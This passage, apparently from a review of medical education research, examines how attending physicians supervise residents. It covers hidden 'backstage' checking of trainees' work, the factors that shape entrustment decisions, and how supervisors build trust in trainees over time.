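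Later studies agree with Kennedy and colleagues about the qualities, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Of the ten studies in ten Cate and Chen's review, only Kennedy and colleagues' Canadian study used observation. The others mostly asked people what they valued. Ten Cate had taken part in some of the studies, and he and Chen say that Kennedy and colleagues' four dimensions influenced how they organized their own themes. Those themes are capability, humility, integrity and reliability, which correspond closely to the original four, plus agency, meaning a proactive attitude to work, safety and learning.

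*Supervising for trust in an EPA based curriculum*, a more recent observational study from dentistry, draws on 56 hours of watching dental supervisors and interviews with nine of them. The researchers saw all the influences already known from the literature, including ten Cate and Chen's five qualities, but they knew the list beforehand and so were more likely to find what was on it. A less expected finding was that supervisors' conversations with students about entrustment rarely went beyond technical skill. A supervisor who doubted a student's honesty or carefulness might therefore talk to her only about her drilling.

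## Field observation of how supervisors check trainees' work

An attending can check what a resident tells her by looking up the blood result, asking the nurse, or examining the patient herself. In 2007, Kennedy and colleagues described how supervisors do this, using observations and interviews from the same Canadian teams as their 2008 paper on the four dimensions of trustworthiness. Hospitals were under pressure at the time to increase supervision, but it was unclear whether that meant more feedback, more watching, or attendings doing more of the work themselves.

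### Four kinds of oversight

Kennedy and colleagues used the term "clinical oversight" for what supervisors do to make sure that patients get good care, as distinct from teaching. (The term is broader than ACGME's "oversight.")

Routine oversight is monitoring that the supervisor plans in advance, such as daily rounds. The trainee presents findings, and the supervisor asks questions and usually confirms or adjusts the trainee's plan. This oversight can be very thorough. For example, some hospitals require supervisors to repeat every history and physical examination that a medical student does.

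Responsive oversight is a double-check prompted by a concern. The trainee may ask for it, or the supervisor may be worried by a very sick patient, a nurse's warning or a story that doesn't fit. One team wanted to send home a man with severe lung disease because he was well enough to go outside to smoke, but his blood tests looked terrible, so the attending went over his examination again very carefully. General doubt about a trainee can also prompt double-checks. Another supervisor had little confidence in one trainee's physical examinations and constantly rechecked them.

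In direct patient care, the supervisor takes over as the patient's doctor, for one task or for everything. During one observation, a team was examining a woman with lung cancer when her heart rate rose sharply. The attending briefly discussed the risks of treatment with the senior resident, then fetched a drug and injected it without discussing the plan with the patient's junior resident.

In backstage oversight, supervisors check trainees' work without the trainees being directly aware of it. They can do this out of habit or in response to a particular worry, so backstage oversight can also be routine or responsive. For example, an attending who reads every blood result from her office each afternoon is doing routine backstage oversight.

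### From rounds to taking over

The earlier invented case of the woman with heart failure and low potassium can also illustrate how one kind of oversight leads to another. On morning rounds, the resident reports the low result and says he has ordered potassium and will repeat the test at six. The attending asks a few questions and agrees, which is routine oversight. At seven she opens the record at home, as she does most evenings, and finds no new result. The resident, who is on call, doesn't know she has looked. If she had found a normal result, she would have closed the record without telling him.

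Instead, the attending phones the resident. He has been busy with an admission, promises to send the test now, and says the heart tracing is fine. Her check is now responsive and no longer hidden. She opens the tracing herself, sees changes that don't match his description, and drives in. By the time she arrives, the patient's heart has gone into a dangerous rhythm, and she takes over the treatment. The next morning the patient is stable and the resident presents the case on rounds as usual, although the attending may read his results more closely from now on.

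The supervisor could also have ordered the test and more potassium from home without phoning. That might have protected the patient just as well, but the resident would have believed he had managed the patient alone.

### What attendings check out of sight

In the Canadian fieldwork, attendings read laboratory results on the computer and examined patients while the trainee was busy elsewhere or had gone home after a night on call. One attending double-checked all the blood work, "not because I don't trust them" but in case somebody had missed something, and added, "I am a little more careful than they think." Attendings also learned of problems from nurses. An emergency attending described nurses coming to get help when a patient was having a seizure and the resident wasn't coping.

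Electronic records let attendings do much of this checking from home. For *Attending Physician Remote Access of the Electronic Health Record* (2017), Martin, Tulla and colleagues surveyed and interviewed attendings at the University of Chicago in 2012, shortly after they had finished a rotation on the general medicine wards. They collected 59 surveys from 45 attendings, some of whom took part after more than one rotation. In 57 surveys, the attending had used the record remotely. In 54, the attending had found information that residents had not adequately passed on, and in 55, the attending had changed a patient's care as a result. These figures rest on attendings' own recollections, and only 15 surveys described finding such information at least three times a week.

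An attending can now follow a ward round from elsewhere by reading the notes. Noble, Hilder and colleagues (2023), in *Supervisory knowing in practice across medical specialities*, interviewed 19 senior doctors at an Australian hospital. One described sitting in an office, reading the notes while two junior doctors did the round, and disagreeing with them aloud. This counts as backstage oversight only if the two junior doctors don't know that the supervisor is doing this.

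There is much less evidence from operating rooms, which the Canadian fieldwork did not cover. In an online forum thread, *resident level of autonomy*, an anonymous doctor recalled letting residents start an anesthetic alone only in their last month of training, while the doctor was "right outside peeking in the window." This is a single recollection, and the residents may well have known they were being watched.

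Outpatient work can go unchecked even though it is recorded electronically. Between visits, residents answer patients' messages and act on test results that arrive in an electronic inbox. *Supervising Trainee Inter-Visit Care Using EHR Learning Analytics* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that 20 percent of internal medicine program directors knew of harm or near misses from residents' unsupervised inbox decisions. The article proposes supervising this work with data on how trainees use the electronic health record, though its subtitle mentions such monitoring as a possible threat to their well-being.

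### Why attendings hide their checks

The supervisors Kennedy and colleagues studied believed that trainees need some independence to learn. Visible checking can undermine that independence. According to earlier research summarized in *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment* (2023), too much oversight can make trainees feel distrusted and can also stop them from voicing concerns on rounds, which is a safety problem.

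Visible checking may also weaken a resident's sense of responsibility for the patient. In *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care*, Gin, Tsoi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 pediatric residents about their first year on the wards, where their supervisors were mostly senior residents. The residents took micromanagement and duplicated work as signs of distrust, and felt less ownership of their patients. When the support suited the task, they felt more ownership and took a larger part in decisions. An attending who checks out of sight might protect the patient and preserve the resident's sense of ownership, but the interviews were not about hidden checks.

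An attending can also learn more about a resident from hidden checks. If she asks about potassium on every round, he will look it up beforehand, and she learns little about what he does when he doesn't expect the question. One Chicago attending described a "trust but verify" policy of checking some things at random and saying nothing if they were fine.

### Whether hidden checks mislead trainees

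The main objection to backstage oversight is that it gives trainees a false picture of their own independence. Sebok-Syer, Chahine and colleagues (2018) raise this concern in *Considering the interdependence of clinical performance*, citing the 2007 fieldwork. If a resident gets through three months without a serious mistake because his attending has been quietly correcting his omissions, he will probably conclude that he is ready to work alone. His discernment suffers because he can't learn his limits when someone else deals with the consequences of exceeding them. One faculty member told Sebok-Syer and colleagues about changing trainees' notes and perhaps mentioning it at the next meeting, but never seeing half of those trainees again.

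Fuglestad and Schenarts (2017) made a related criticism in *Supervision Is Not Education*, a commentary on the Chicago study. Before electronic records, an attending had to get information from the resident, who had to decide what was important and could see how the attending used it. Now the attending can find the information and act on it without talking to the resident. In 32 of the Chicago surveys, attendings reported phoning in immediate changes from home, but those calls went to the team covering the patients at that hour. Attendings more often made changes on rounds the next day, when the residents were more likely to hear the reasons. Martin and colleagues did not ask residents for their views or measure how often attendings told them about the changes.

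Secrecy can also harm the patient directly. Huda, Faden and Goldszmidt (2017), in *Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role*, studied senior residents who supervised junior trainees overnight at two Canadian centers. They classed managing a patient without the junior trainee's knowledge as detrimental. One senior resident recalled a morning when a medical student "had no idea about half the stuff" the senior had done overnight. At these hospitals, the junior trainee presents the new patient to the attending in the morning, so anything the trainee doesn't know may be missing from the discussion of what to do next.

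This is mostly an argument against hiding corrections, and less against hiding the checks themselves. An attending can read the record without announcing it and still tell the resident whenever she finds a mistake or changes an order. She can also say at the start of the rotation that she reads the record in the evenings, without saying which patients she will check.

Residents may not mind knowing that others check their work. One told Sebok-Syer and colleagues about an exceptionally busy night when the attending noticed in the record how many new patients there were, phoned at about eleven, and asked whether the resident was worried about any of them. The resident found it comforting that somebody was watching. A pediatric resident interviewed by Gin, Tsoi and colleagues felt like the one making the decisions while knowing that "everyone else is thinking about the patient too." These are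 only two residents, but their accounts suggest that trainees can still feel responsible when they know others are checking.

Fuglestad and Schenarts wanted remote checking to become a form of teaching. Residents would write down their reasoning as well as the plan, and attendings would read the notes at several points and discuss any errors. This would take time for both groups. The commentary cites earlier findings that fewer than 30 percent of residents received feedback on their notes and that residents viewed only 60 percent of attendings' notes.

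Checking everything openly avoids the deception, but it can leave residents with little practice at working alone. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility* (2025) reports a survey of pathology programs, with 32 responses, in which no program let residents issue final reports with review only afterward. A pathology resident in the study by Sebok-Syer and colleagues complained that they could not sign out even the simplest specimen the day before graduation but could sign out everything the day after.

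Kennedy and colleagues suggested in 2007 that researchers compare the effects of different amounts of backstage oversight, meaning checking that is hidden from trainees. The later studies described here did not do so, and it remains unclear how much this checking distorts residents' views of their own ability.

### Whether support reflects the attending's opinion

In *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021) examined whether the amount of help and checking an attending gave a resident reflected how competent the attending thought the resident was. They studied ten pairs of an attending and a second- or third-year resident on internal medicine wards at three Canadian hospitals. The program had assigned each pair to work together for two weeks. An observer followed each pair on two days about a week apart. At the end of each observed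 day, the researchers interviewed the attending and the resident separately about what had happened and how competent the attending thought the resident was. They had recruited attendings with a reputation for adjusting their supervision to the trainee, which should have made a link easier to find.

Researchers found no consistent relationship, in 37 incidents, between whether attendings stepped in and how they judged the resident's ability. One attending stepped in five times, including to lead a team meeting, handle the bureaucracy around a patient's fitness to drive, and treat a patient with a life-threatening condition, yet called the resident "a very strong clinician." The reasons for stepping in included the approaching weekend, when few services would be available, and a complicated problem that the resident might not have met before.

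Supervisors also changed their opinions of trainees without changing how they supervised them. One attending learned that a resident working alone overnight had delayed important care. The attending thought somewhat less of the resident afterward but reported supervising the resident the same way, and the observer saw no difference. The 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues would have predicted closer supervision.

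A request for help could even improve an attending's opinion of a resident. One resident didn't recognize the disease behind a set of laboratory results and asked about it. The attending noted a minor gap in knowledge but was reassured that the resident had seen that the pattern was abnormal, and gave this discernment slightly more weight than the gap. The same attending had been impressed by how the resident ran team meetings and gradually stopped going to them, but found a couple of days later that the resident could have handled some things better.

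Attendings in five of the ten pairs monitored work without directly observing it, which Gilchrist and colleagues called "checking up and checking behind." Three did so after the resident had impressed them, and one after the resident had not. Although they held different opinions of their residents, any of them might have ticked "I didn't have to be there" on a form that records what the supervisor did. Gilchrist and colleagues therefore recommended that supervisors also write down their reasons.

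The result is less surprising because the pairs were volunteers and the residents were probably competent or better. If all the residents are good, differences in competence can't explain much of the variation in supervision, and the patient's condition will seem to matter more. The researchers also saw each attending with only one resident, so they couldn't tell whether an attending would have watched a weak resident more closely. They followed the residents during the day, so they may have missed some of the attendings' hidden checks. The study is good evidence that an attending's help is a poor guide to her opinion of a competent resident, but it provides little evidence about weak residents.

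### Whose work the attending is judging

The attending's opinion may rest on work the resident did not do alone. Sebok-Syer and colleagues asked 11 faculty members and 10 senior residents, from 12 specialties at one Canadian medical school, for examples of independent work by trainees. Most could think of some, but all spent much of the interview on exceptions. The researchers called this interdependence "coupling." Ordering tests and drugs was among the most common examples, yet residents often agreed on an order with the supervisor before placing it, and the record might show only the resident's name.

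Coupling was especially strong in the operating room and the delivery room. An obstetrician let residents deliver babies with forceps but always watched. A surgeon who regarded his patients' outcomes as his own took over whenever he thought a resident was about to make a mistake, so he never found out whether the resident would have noticed it in time.

Other team members also affect what an observer sees of a trainee's work. A senior resident may have reviewed a medical student's plan before the attending hears it, and in some hospitals a social worker obtains a patient's informed consent, which is supposed to be one of the tasks entrusted to new residents. Supervisors may also steer trainees toward sicker patients, so the number of scans a resident orders depends partly on which patients they were given.

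Backstage oversight makes the problem worse for the next supervisor. If an attending quietly corrects a resident's orders for two weeks and then hands the ward to a colleague, the colleague sees well-managed patients and may give the resident more freedom than the first attending would have. Sebok-Syer and colleagues proposed that assessments take into account which supervisor a trainee worked with, where and when, but the colleague would still need to know what the first attending had corrected.

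## Interviews on how task, patient and circumstances shape the decision

In the Canadian study of ten pairs, an attending might step in because a weekend was coming, whatever she thought of the resident. Other researchers have asked attendings and residents to talk through such decisions case by case, which brings out how much depends on things other than the resident. Some of this work builds on an early study of anesthesia in the Dutch city of Utrecht, which Sterkenburg, Barach and colleagues (2010) published as *When Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*

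An anesthetized patient can run out of oxygen within minutes if the breathing tube is in the wrong place, so it matters how close the attending is. Sterkenburg and colleagues studied how attending anesthesiologists decide how much independence to give residents. They sorted the factors into four groups: the task, the supervisor, the circumstances, and the trainee together with the trainee's relationship with the supervisor. (The 2016 group led by ten Cate later listed the relationship separately.) The trainee factors included trustworthiness, medical knowledge and level of training. The first three groups don't depend on the resident's qualities, so an attending may supervise the same resident differently from one case to the next.

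### 535 mentions of trust in Chicago

In *How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, Choo, Arora and colleagues (2014) applied the Utrecht scheme to general medicine by reanalyzing 90 interviews from 2006 with residents and attendings at the University of Chicago. The interviewer met each person within a week of their last night on call and used the critical incident technique, which means asking about particular events instead of general opinions. Interviewees described two or three important decisions from that night and gave examples of good and bad supervision.

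Two of the researchers sorted the 535 mentions of factors that affected trust into four groups. Of these, 170 concerned the trainee, 146 the task, 120 the supervisor and 99 the system, which covered factors that nobody on the team could change. The most common topics were the resident's medical knowledge (39 mentions), discharges and transfers (37), the resident's previous clinical experience (36), the attending's approachability (34) and the atmosphere in the team (33).

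Choo and colleagues note that their results agree with those from Utrecht, and take this as a sign that the same factors matter in every specialty. The agreement is weak evidence, because they had started from the Utrecht groups and Barach was an author of both papers. The paper does add new details. Some attendings, for instance, trusted residents less for being absent, even when the rules on working hours had sent them home. One complained of being in the hospital more often than the residents who were supposed to be in charge. A resident who was away yesterday knows less about the patient today, which has little to do with the resident's character or skill.

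### Why the counts don't measure influence

The Chicago figures, 32 percent for the trainee and 27 percent for the task, depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the answers, so they don't reliably measure how much each counts in the decision. The researchers put the resident's year of training and previous experience, which had 61 mentions between them, under "system." Moving these to "trainee" would raise that group to 231 mentions and reduce the system group to 38.

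Many of the mentions are also about a different decision, the resident's choice to ask for help. Choo and colleagues defined task factors as whatever encouraged or discouraged contact with the supervisor, and several of their examples plainly come from residents explaining when they call. Similarly, an attending's approachability affects whether a resident dares to ask for help. These factors matter for safety, but we learn little from them about when an attending is willing to leave.

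People also tend not to mention what is the same in every case. Time of day came up only six times in the Chicago interviews, but the interviewer had asked about decisions made on a call night, so people had little reason to say it was late. Honesty came up 13 times, a third as often as medical knowledge. An attending who has never caught a resident lying may have no incident to describe, even if a single lie would end her trust. Choo and colleagues included the finding about absences due to working-hour rules in their abstract, although it fell under a topic with only five mentions, so they did not treat frequency as importance either.

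How researchers ask about these decisions can also change the answers. Mitzman and Way (2019), in *Block versus Longitudinal Scheduling of Emergency Medicine Residents' Rotation*, surveyed attendings in an American pediatric emergency department, and 38 replied. In response to an open question about how they decided which patients a resident could see, 71 percent said they had no part in the decision, because residents took the next patient based on how sick the children were and how long they had waited. But when the same attendings were given a list of possible factors, 71 percent selected the resident's ability and 68 percent selected how well they knew the resident. Many must therefore have selected factors for a decision they had said they didn't make.

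*Faculty Decision Making in Ad Hoc Entrustment of Pediatric Critical Care Fellows* (2025) tested what influences supervision decisions by surveying 178 American attendings about fellows, doctors who have finished residency and are training in a subspecialty. Each attending chose a level of supervision for 16 vignettes that varied in how sick the child was, how well the attending knew the fellow, the fellow's year of training and the task. Sickness, acquaintance and task all significantly affected the choice. Year of training was not among the significant influences, although interviewees in other studies often mention it. This may be because all the fellows had finished residency, and a first-year and a third-year fellow differ much less than a fellow and a first-year resident. Because the cases were hypothetical, the attendings might choose differently in practice.

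### Sicker patients and harder tasks

Attendings come in for some patients regardless of who the trainee is. For *Entrustment Decision Making in the Intensive Care Unit*, Conroy, McCallister and Gustin (2024) interviewed ten attendings at an Ohio hospital about decisions they had just made. The interviews took place while the attendings were working on the unit or within three days of finishing, so that the details would be fresh. One attending listed the cases that made coming in at night "almost kind of automatic": a patient on a ventilator whose oxygen was very low, a young person, someone with asthma, a pregnant woman, or a patient about to go on a machine that does the work of the lungs. Another had taken over from a trainee when a patient got worse and a lot was happening at once, and said that trust was not the issue.

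The 12 emergency supervisors in *Bridging the gap* similarly said they would watch closely or take over if a patient was unstable or critically ill, however well they knew the PGY1. This suggests that severe illness overrides familiarity with the trainee. The vignette survey's results were slightly different. Attendings were less willing to give up control when the child was sicker, but the researchers found no interaction between sickness and acquaintance, so knowing the fellow seems to have helped about as much with a very sick child as with a more stable one. Both findings could be true if illness overrides familiarity only in the most extreme cases, or only with the least experienced trainees.

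Hospital records from Taiwan suggest that attendings do act on how sick the patient is. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, measured the time from a resident's first order to the attending's first change or note in the record. In three emergency departments, attendings were more likely to get involved within 30 minutes if the patient was older or had a fever, a fast pulse or low blood pressure. The measure is crude because an attending could have been at the bedside and agreed with everything without entering anything in the record. Unlike interviews, however, it doesn't rely on people to remember or explain what they did.

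A task can also call for closer supervision without being medically difficult. In Chicago, attendings were happy to leave routine corrections of blood salts to the residents, and one would not phone about a potassium of 3, which is low. But they expected to hear about discharges and transfers, even in simple cases. One likely reason is that doctors can correct a mistake on the ward during the next morning's round, but may not see a patient who has gone home again for weeks. Attendings also got more involved in legal or ethical dilemmas, such as when a family demanded treatment that the doctors thought would not help.

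In pediatrics, supervisors also consider the parents' wishes. For *The greater good*, Tiyyagura, Balmer and colleagues (2014) interviewed 18 supervisors in a pediatric emergency department about how closely they would supervise a resident's procedure. The supervisors considered the resident's confidence, seniority and previous work with them, as well as their own style, the procedure, the patient, the environment and what the parents wanted. They thought simulators were useful for practice but did not accept good performance on one as evidence that a resident was ready.

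The supervisors also admitted leaving out details of a resident's experience when they spoke to families, so that residents they had entrusted with a procedure could perform it. Parents who don't know that the resident is a beginner have no reason to object, so a supervisor can respect parents' preferences while preventing some parents from forming one. When Mitzman and Way gave their attendings a checklist, at most three ticked parental consent for any one decision. That may reflect a different hospital or the checklist's narrower wording, but it would also be consistent with the subject seldom coming up.

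### Nights, workload and distance

Each of these circumstances can lead to either more or less supervision. A heavy workload makes a resident more likely to forget a test or rush a procedure, which is a reason to supervise more closely, but the attending is usually busy too and has less time to supervise. The supervisors in *Bridging the gap* said that PGY1s sometimes had to work with little supervision when the department was crowded. The researchers had not expected this, since time pressure and sick patients would seem to call for more oversight. They thought there must be a limit beyond which a supervisor would insist on being present, but did not establish where it was.

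Mitzman and Way's attendings hardly mentioned crowding, and only one to four of them ticked the state of the department as a factor in any decision. They may have been better staffed, or they may not have counted crowding as a reason because an attending who is stuck with another patient doesn't feel that she chose to let the resident work alone.

An attending's distance from the patient affects her decision in two opposing ways. If she is next door, she can let a resident try something difficult because she can be at the bedside in seconds. If she is 25 minutes away, the resident must cope for that long before she arrives, so she needs more trust in the resident to stay where she is. But going in also takes much more effort than walking down a corridor, which makes her more likely to stay. The nearness of attendings and support staff came up ten times in the Chicago interviews, so people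 do think about distance, but this doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Other staff can make up for the attending's absence. One intensive care attending felt comfortable leaving because a colleague was "literally down the hall." Another let a resident lead a family meeting because the fellow would be there if the resident struggled. Conroy and colleagues therefore describe attendings as judging the team as well as the individual. In their unit, attendings left much of the supervision of residents to the fellow, and one said that his opinion of the residents came almost entirely from rounds. When he lets a resident place a line without him, he may be trusting the fellow far more than the resident. If so, a form that records only his absence would overstate his trust in the resident.

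At night, fewer people are around, most attendings are at home, and residents are more reluctant to call. One Chicago interviewee felt that after 11 p.m. "the threshold is higher" and the patient had to be sicker. An attending who relies on being called may not realize that a resident who doesn't call at night would have called about the same patient at three in the afternoon. She can lower the threshold by telling residents that she wants to be woken, and Chicago interviewees described such statements as part of a supportive team.

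Attendings and trainees can also agree in advance on how independently the trainee will work. An intensive care attending asked a trainee what she had done before, showed her how he usually did the task, and handed the patient back with instructions to call if she felt uncomfortable or the patient didn't follow the expected course. A fellow offered to hold a family meeting alone if the attending was comfortable with it. Conroy and colleagues compare this to a negotiation. It gives the attending some evidence of the trainee's discernment before the trainee works alone, and it replaces a vague duty to call with specific reasons for calling.

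### Trust and necessity

These circumstances can leave a resident with less supervision on a riskier case, as an invented example shows. At eleven in the morning, a second-year anesthesia resident anesthetizes a healthy 30-year-old for a hernia repair. The attending has no other urgent work and stands beside him throughout. At three the next morning, a 70-year-old with a perforated bowel needs an operation at once. The only attending in the building is with a woman who is bleeding heavily, so the resident starts the anesthetic alone.

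Suppose the healthy patient's risk of serious harm is 0.1 percent with the attending present and 0.2 percent without her. The older man's risk is 4 percent with her and 7 percent without her, but it rises to 12 percent if he waits an hour until she is free. Her presence would reduce the older man's risk by 30 times as much as the healthy patient's. She is still present for the healthy patient and not for him, because in the morning this doesn't take her away from another patient, while at night the man would have to wait for her or the bleeding woman would have to do without her. Letting the resident start is the best choice available, and it doesn't mean she thinks he is ready.

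The 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues would predict closer supervision at night, since trust is the same and the risk is higher. It can explain the case only if the attending's perceived risk also includes the danger of making the patient wait. *Bridging the gap* cites an earlier American study that found something similar in practice, with trainees getting more independence than their supervisors had previously trusted them with, for example on night shifts.

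Conroy and colleagues call independence incidental when trainees do things alone because nobody is there to watch. Their attendings had clinics at other sites and took night calls from home. One attending called the independence he had given "a little bit artificial" for this reason. Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues (2026) interviewed inexperienced family medicine supervisors for *Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, and these supervisors described the trust they extended under work pressure as "fake."

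*Bridging the gap* nevertheless reports that entrustment increased when the department was busy. This is correct if entrustment only means less supervision, but if it means the supervisor's confidence in the trainee, the finding shows only that supervision fell. The two can be separated only by knowing whether the attending would still have left if she had been free to stay. She would not have left the hernia repair, since she was free and stayed. Her absence from the emergency doesn't show whether she would have stayed if she had been free.

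Some forms for rating residents have attendings record how much supervision they gave. On these, the resident would get a higher rating for the emergency than for the hernia, even though the attending did not trust him more. Conroy and colleagues prefer forward-looking forms, which at least let her leave the bleeding woman in the other room out of her rating.

Hospital records also don't show whether an attending waited to make changes because they trusted the resident or because they were busy. Chen and colleagues found that patients were more likely to return to the emergency department within three days when the attending's first change came after two hours or more. Compared with gaps of under 30 minutes, the odds of return were 11 percent higher for gaps of 120 to 210 minutes and 26 percent higher for longer ones, with no clear difference for gaps of 30 to 120 minutes. Long gaps may be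 bad for patients, but they may also be most common on crowded days, when all care suffers.

Leaving trainees alone out of necessity can still lead to trust later. Conroy and colleagues found that attendings considered the results of incidental independence when they next decided how closely to supervise. For example, an attending who has to leave for clinic gets some evidence of what her residents can do without her. One of the intensive care attendings, whose fellows had complained of too little autonomy in his first year, said having to go to clinic had helped him feel better about letting go.

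## Interviews on how trust grows between a supervisor and a trainee

An attending who has seen a resident cope alone can draw on that experience when deciding whether to trust the resident again, but on the first day of a rotation she has no such experience and patients still need treatment. *How clinical supervisors develop trust in their trainees* (Hauer, Oza and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 43 attendings on the internal medicine wards of two institutions. The interviewers asked each attending about the senior resident they were supervising at the time.

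### The first days

Some attendings gave the resident a lot of freedom at once, which they described as a leap of faith. Others supervised closely and waited to see whether problems came up, and some weren't sure where to start. In practice, they behaved much alike. They checked the resident's work behind the scenes and made themselves easy to reach, and many who said they trusted the resident still checked often.

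Few attendings had useful information about a resident in advance. The previous attending might report that the resident was great and the interns were wonderful, with no detail. Some attendings had also known a resident's reputation, good or bad, to be wrong, so they preferred to ignore it and start afresh. Attendings compared the resident with what they would have done themselves, or with what they expected of someone in that year of training. They watched the resident lead rounds and inferred from this how well the resident would treat patients and perform procedures. That inference is weak, since someone who runs orderly rounds may still freeze when a patient starts bleeding at night. Only a few attendings mentioned feedback from interns or students. They mostly judged patients' views indirectly, from an impression that the patients were content and getting good care.

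Most attendings reached a judgment within hours or days. Some needed a four-day cycle of night calls, and others needed up to two weeks. Two attendings reached a judgment faster by discussing real or hypothetical cases with the resident to probe the resident's reasoning. Ten Cate's group would probably call much of this initial trust, based on first impressions, although the attendings often thought they had seen enough to judge.

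In Dutch general practice, a supervisor has the same trainee for a whole year, and so has more reason to wait before trusting them. For *Supervisors' approaches to the early entrustment of clinical tasks* (2022), de Jonge, Govaerts and colleagues watched four supervisors and their new trainees for 56 hours. They visited in the first or second week and again between the third and fifth, then interviewed the supervisors. The supervisors had read the trainees' applications and interviewed them months earlier, but had not seen their grades.

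All four trainees were seeing some patients alone within a few days. They treated minor ailments and other common, simple problems, and made some house calls. They had first watched their supervisors at work, and the supervisors had told them when to ask for help, for example in any emergency. The supervisors said that at this stage they cared more about whether a trainee reflected on her work, knew her limits and asked for help in time than about how well she did a particular task. When one trainee couldn't take a complete history from a patient, she asked her supervisor for help, and he counted this in her favor.

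The supervisors were handing over easy work with help close by, which makes this weaker support for character over skill than it looks. A trainee who misjudges a sore throat will rarely do much harm before somebody notices, so a supervisor who can rely on her to ask for help doesn't yet need to know how skilled she is. De Jonge and colleagues cite a study of obstetrics and gynecology in which such general qualities hardly seemed to affect decisions, perhaps because a trainee delivering a baby with forceps may have no time to ask.

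### What months together add

American residents in internal medicine also work in continuity clinics, where they look after the same outpatients throughout their training. Faculty physicians called preceptors supervise this work. *How preceptors develop trust in continuity clinic residents* (2021) reports interviews with 16 preceptors at the University of California, San Francisco. Each resident there has about 130 patients and spends about 150 half-days in clinic over three years. An assigned preceptor stays with the resident for at least one of those years and sometimes all three.

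The preceptors valued this time because they could see patterns in a resident's work. A resident who once fails to ask a patient in pain about depression may have been in a hurry, but by the fourth time it is a habit. Preceptors could also see whether a resident acted on their feedback, which a two-week rotation may be too short to show. When they had no history with a resident, they tended to rely on the resident's year of training instead.

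Some preceptors also knew the patients. One said she knew immediately when a resident seeing one of her patients had missed an important part of the history. She could compare the resident's account with what she had learned about the patient over years, while a ward attending who has just met both the patient and the resident has to take much of the history on trust.

A supervisor who works with a resident over time can also see whether the resident follows through. Suppose a resident starts a patient on a new blood pressure drug in March and promises to check her kidney function two weeks later. An attending on a short rotation will hear a sensible plan and leave before the test is due. A preceptor who sees the same resident in April can find out whether he ordered the test, read the result and told the patient.

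A supervisor can also learn when a particular trainee asks for help. One of the Dutch supervisors described days when his trainee hardly asked for supervision and others when she might ask ten times. On her first day, he could have inferred very little from her not asking. After several months, he could notice that she had not asked about a child with a fever, though she usually did.

The trainee may also become more willing to talk. For *Insight in the development of the mutual trust relationship*, Bonnie, Visser and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with 15 general practice trainers and 34 trainees in Amsterdam. The trainees found it harder to build a personal connection on hospital rotations of three to six months than in a year with one or two general practitioners. One said that a poor relationship with a trainer had made it harder to show vulnerability. Supervisors who rely on trainees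 to admit what they don't know therefore learn less when the relationship is short or poor. However, the hospital rotations also differed from the general practice year in ways other than length, and the study included no hospital trainers.

Much of the earlier evidence for continuity comes from medical students in longitudinal integrated clerkships. *Reflecting on 12 years of training medical students* (2024) explains that these clerkships place students in one clinical environment for six months or more, instead of moving them between hospital departments every few weeks. Bonnie and colleagues cite research in which students on such placements viewed their supervisors' feedback more constructively. Students have much less independence than residents, though, so their experience shows more about learning from a supervisor than about when a supervisor can safely leave them to work alone.

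### Too little trust and too much

Gin and colleagues interviewed 21 pediatric residents and asked each to recall three cases from the first year: one in which the supervisor had trusted them too little, one too much, and one about the right amount. The residents judged the supervisor's trust by how much help they got, how difficult the task was, how well they and the supervisor communicated, and how busy the ward was.

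With the right amount of trust, residents got guidance suited to what they needed to learn and felt confident and part of the team. Supervisors who trusted residents too little left them out of decisions or gave them only simple work, which made them feel belittled. This often happened early in a rotation, when supervisors tended to watch more closely. A resident who moves to a new supervisor every two weeks may therefore spend much of the year in this early stage.

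Too much trust had mixed effects. It often arose when a busy supervisor gave a resident a hard case and little help. Some residents taught themselves or asked nurses, other residents or attendings, and those who managed the case could gain confidence. One resident said that it "really pushes you to decide something" but that it also felt like "learning in the dark." Others felt alone and worried about their patients' safety. Residents may often have mistaken necessity for trust when, as described earlier, the supervisor had no time.

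These accounts can't show how much trust is best for learning, because the residents themselves decided which cases to call optimal and would naturally choose ones that had gone well. Gin and colleagues also didn't separately measure what the residents learned or what happened to the patients. The interviews are more useful for showing that trainees don't always want more freedom. In the Amsterdam groups, too, a first-year trainee felt very uncomfortable when a trainer showed a great deal of trust, and wondered whether it was deserved.

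### Autonomy and time together

Surgeons give more freedom to residents they know better, according to *Greater faculty familiarity with residents improves intraoperative entrustment* (Sandhu, Thompson and colleagues, 2020). Observers rated how much 56 faculty members entrusted to 73 residents during 225 operations in Michigan. The average score was 2.48 when the surgeon was slightly familiar with the resident, 2.57 when moderately familiar and 2.84 when extremely familiar.

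The residents surgeons know best are often senior, and senior residents would probably get more freedom even from a surgeon who didn't know them. Comparing averages can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of seniority. The vignette survey of pediatric critical care attendings varied acquaintance and year of training separately, and acquaintance still affected how closely attendings said they would supervise, so familiarity itself probably does lead to more autonomy.

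Familiar trainees may or may not deserve the trust they receive. In *Using Learning Analytics to Examine Differences in Assessment Forms* (2022), Lee, Donoff and Ross compared 6,104 short assessment notes about family medicine residents in Canada. Some came from a continuous supervisor, who worked with the resident for six months and then for half a day a week until the end of the two-year program. The rest came from supervisors who met the resident only occasionally. Continuous supervisors more often chose the highest rating, "Carry on, got it," while the others more often chose "In progress."

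Continuous supervisors may have recognized competence that the others hadn't had time to see. They were more likely to assess how well residents managed patients' treatment, which usually takes repeated observation, while the others wrote more about communication and teaching. But continuous supervisors may equally have become generous toward residents they liked. Lee and colleagues did not control for the type of clinical work or the resident's year in the program, and had no independent measure of competence to check the ratings against.

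Supervisors may learn more about a trainee over time without recording it in their written assessments. Singh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of clinical coaching teams*, studied emergency physicians in Ottawa who worked matched shifts with one resident, usually four to six a month for two or three months. For each of 29 physicians, they compared three assessments of a resident the physician was coaching with three of residents the physician was not coaching. Independent raters gave the comments average quality scores of 3.63 and 3.51 out of 5, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Differences between physicians explained 26 percent of the variation in quality. In *Beyond rater cognition* (2016), an earlier study of matched shifts in the same department, written assessments did not improve as the pair worked more shifts together.

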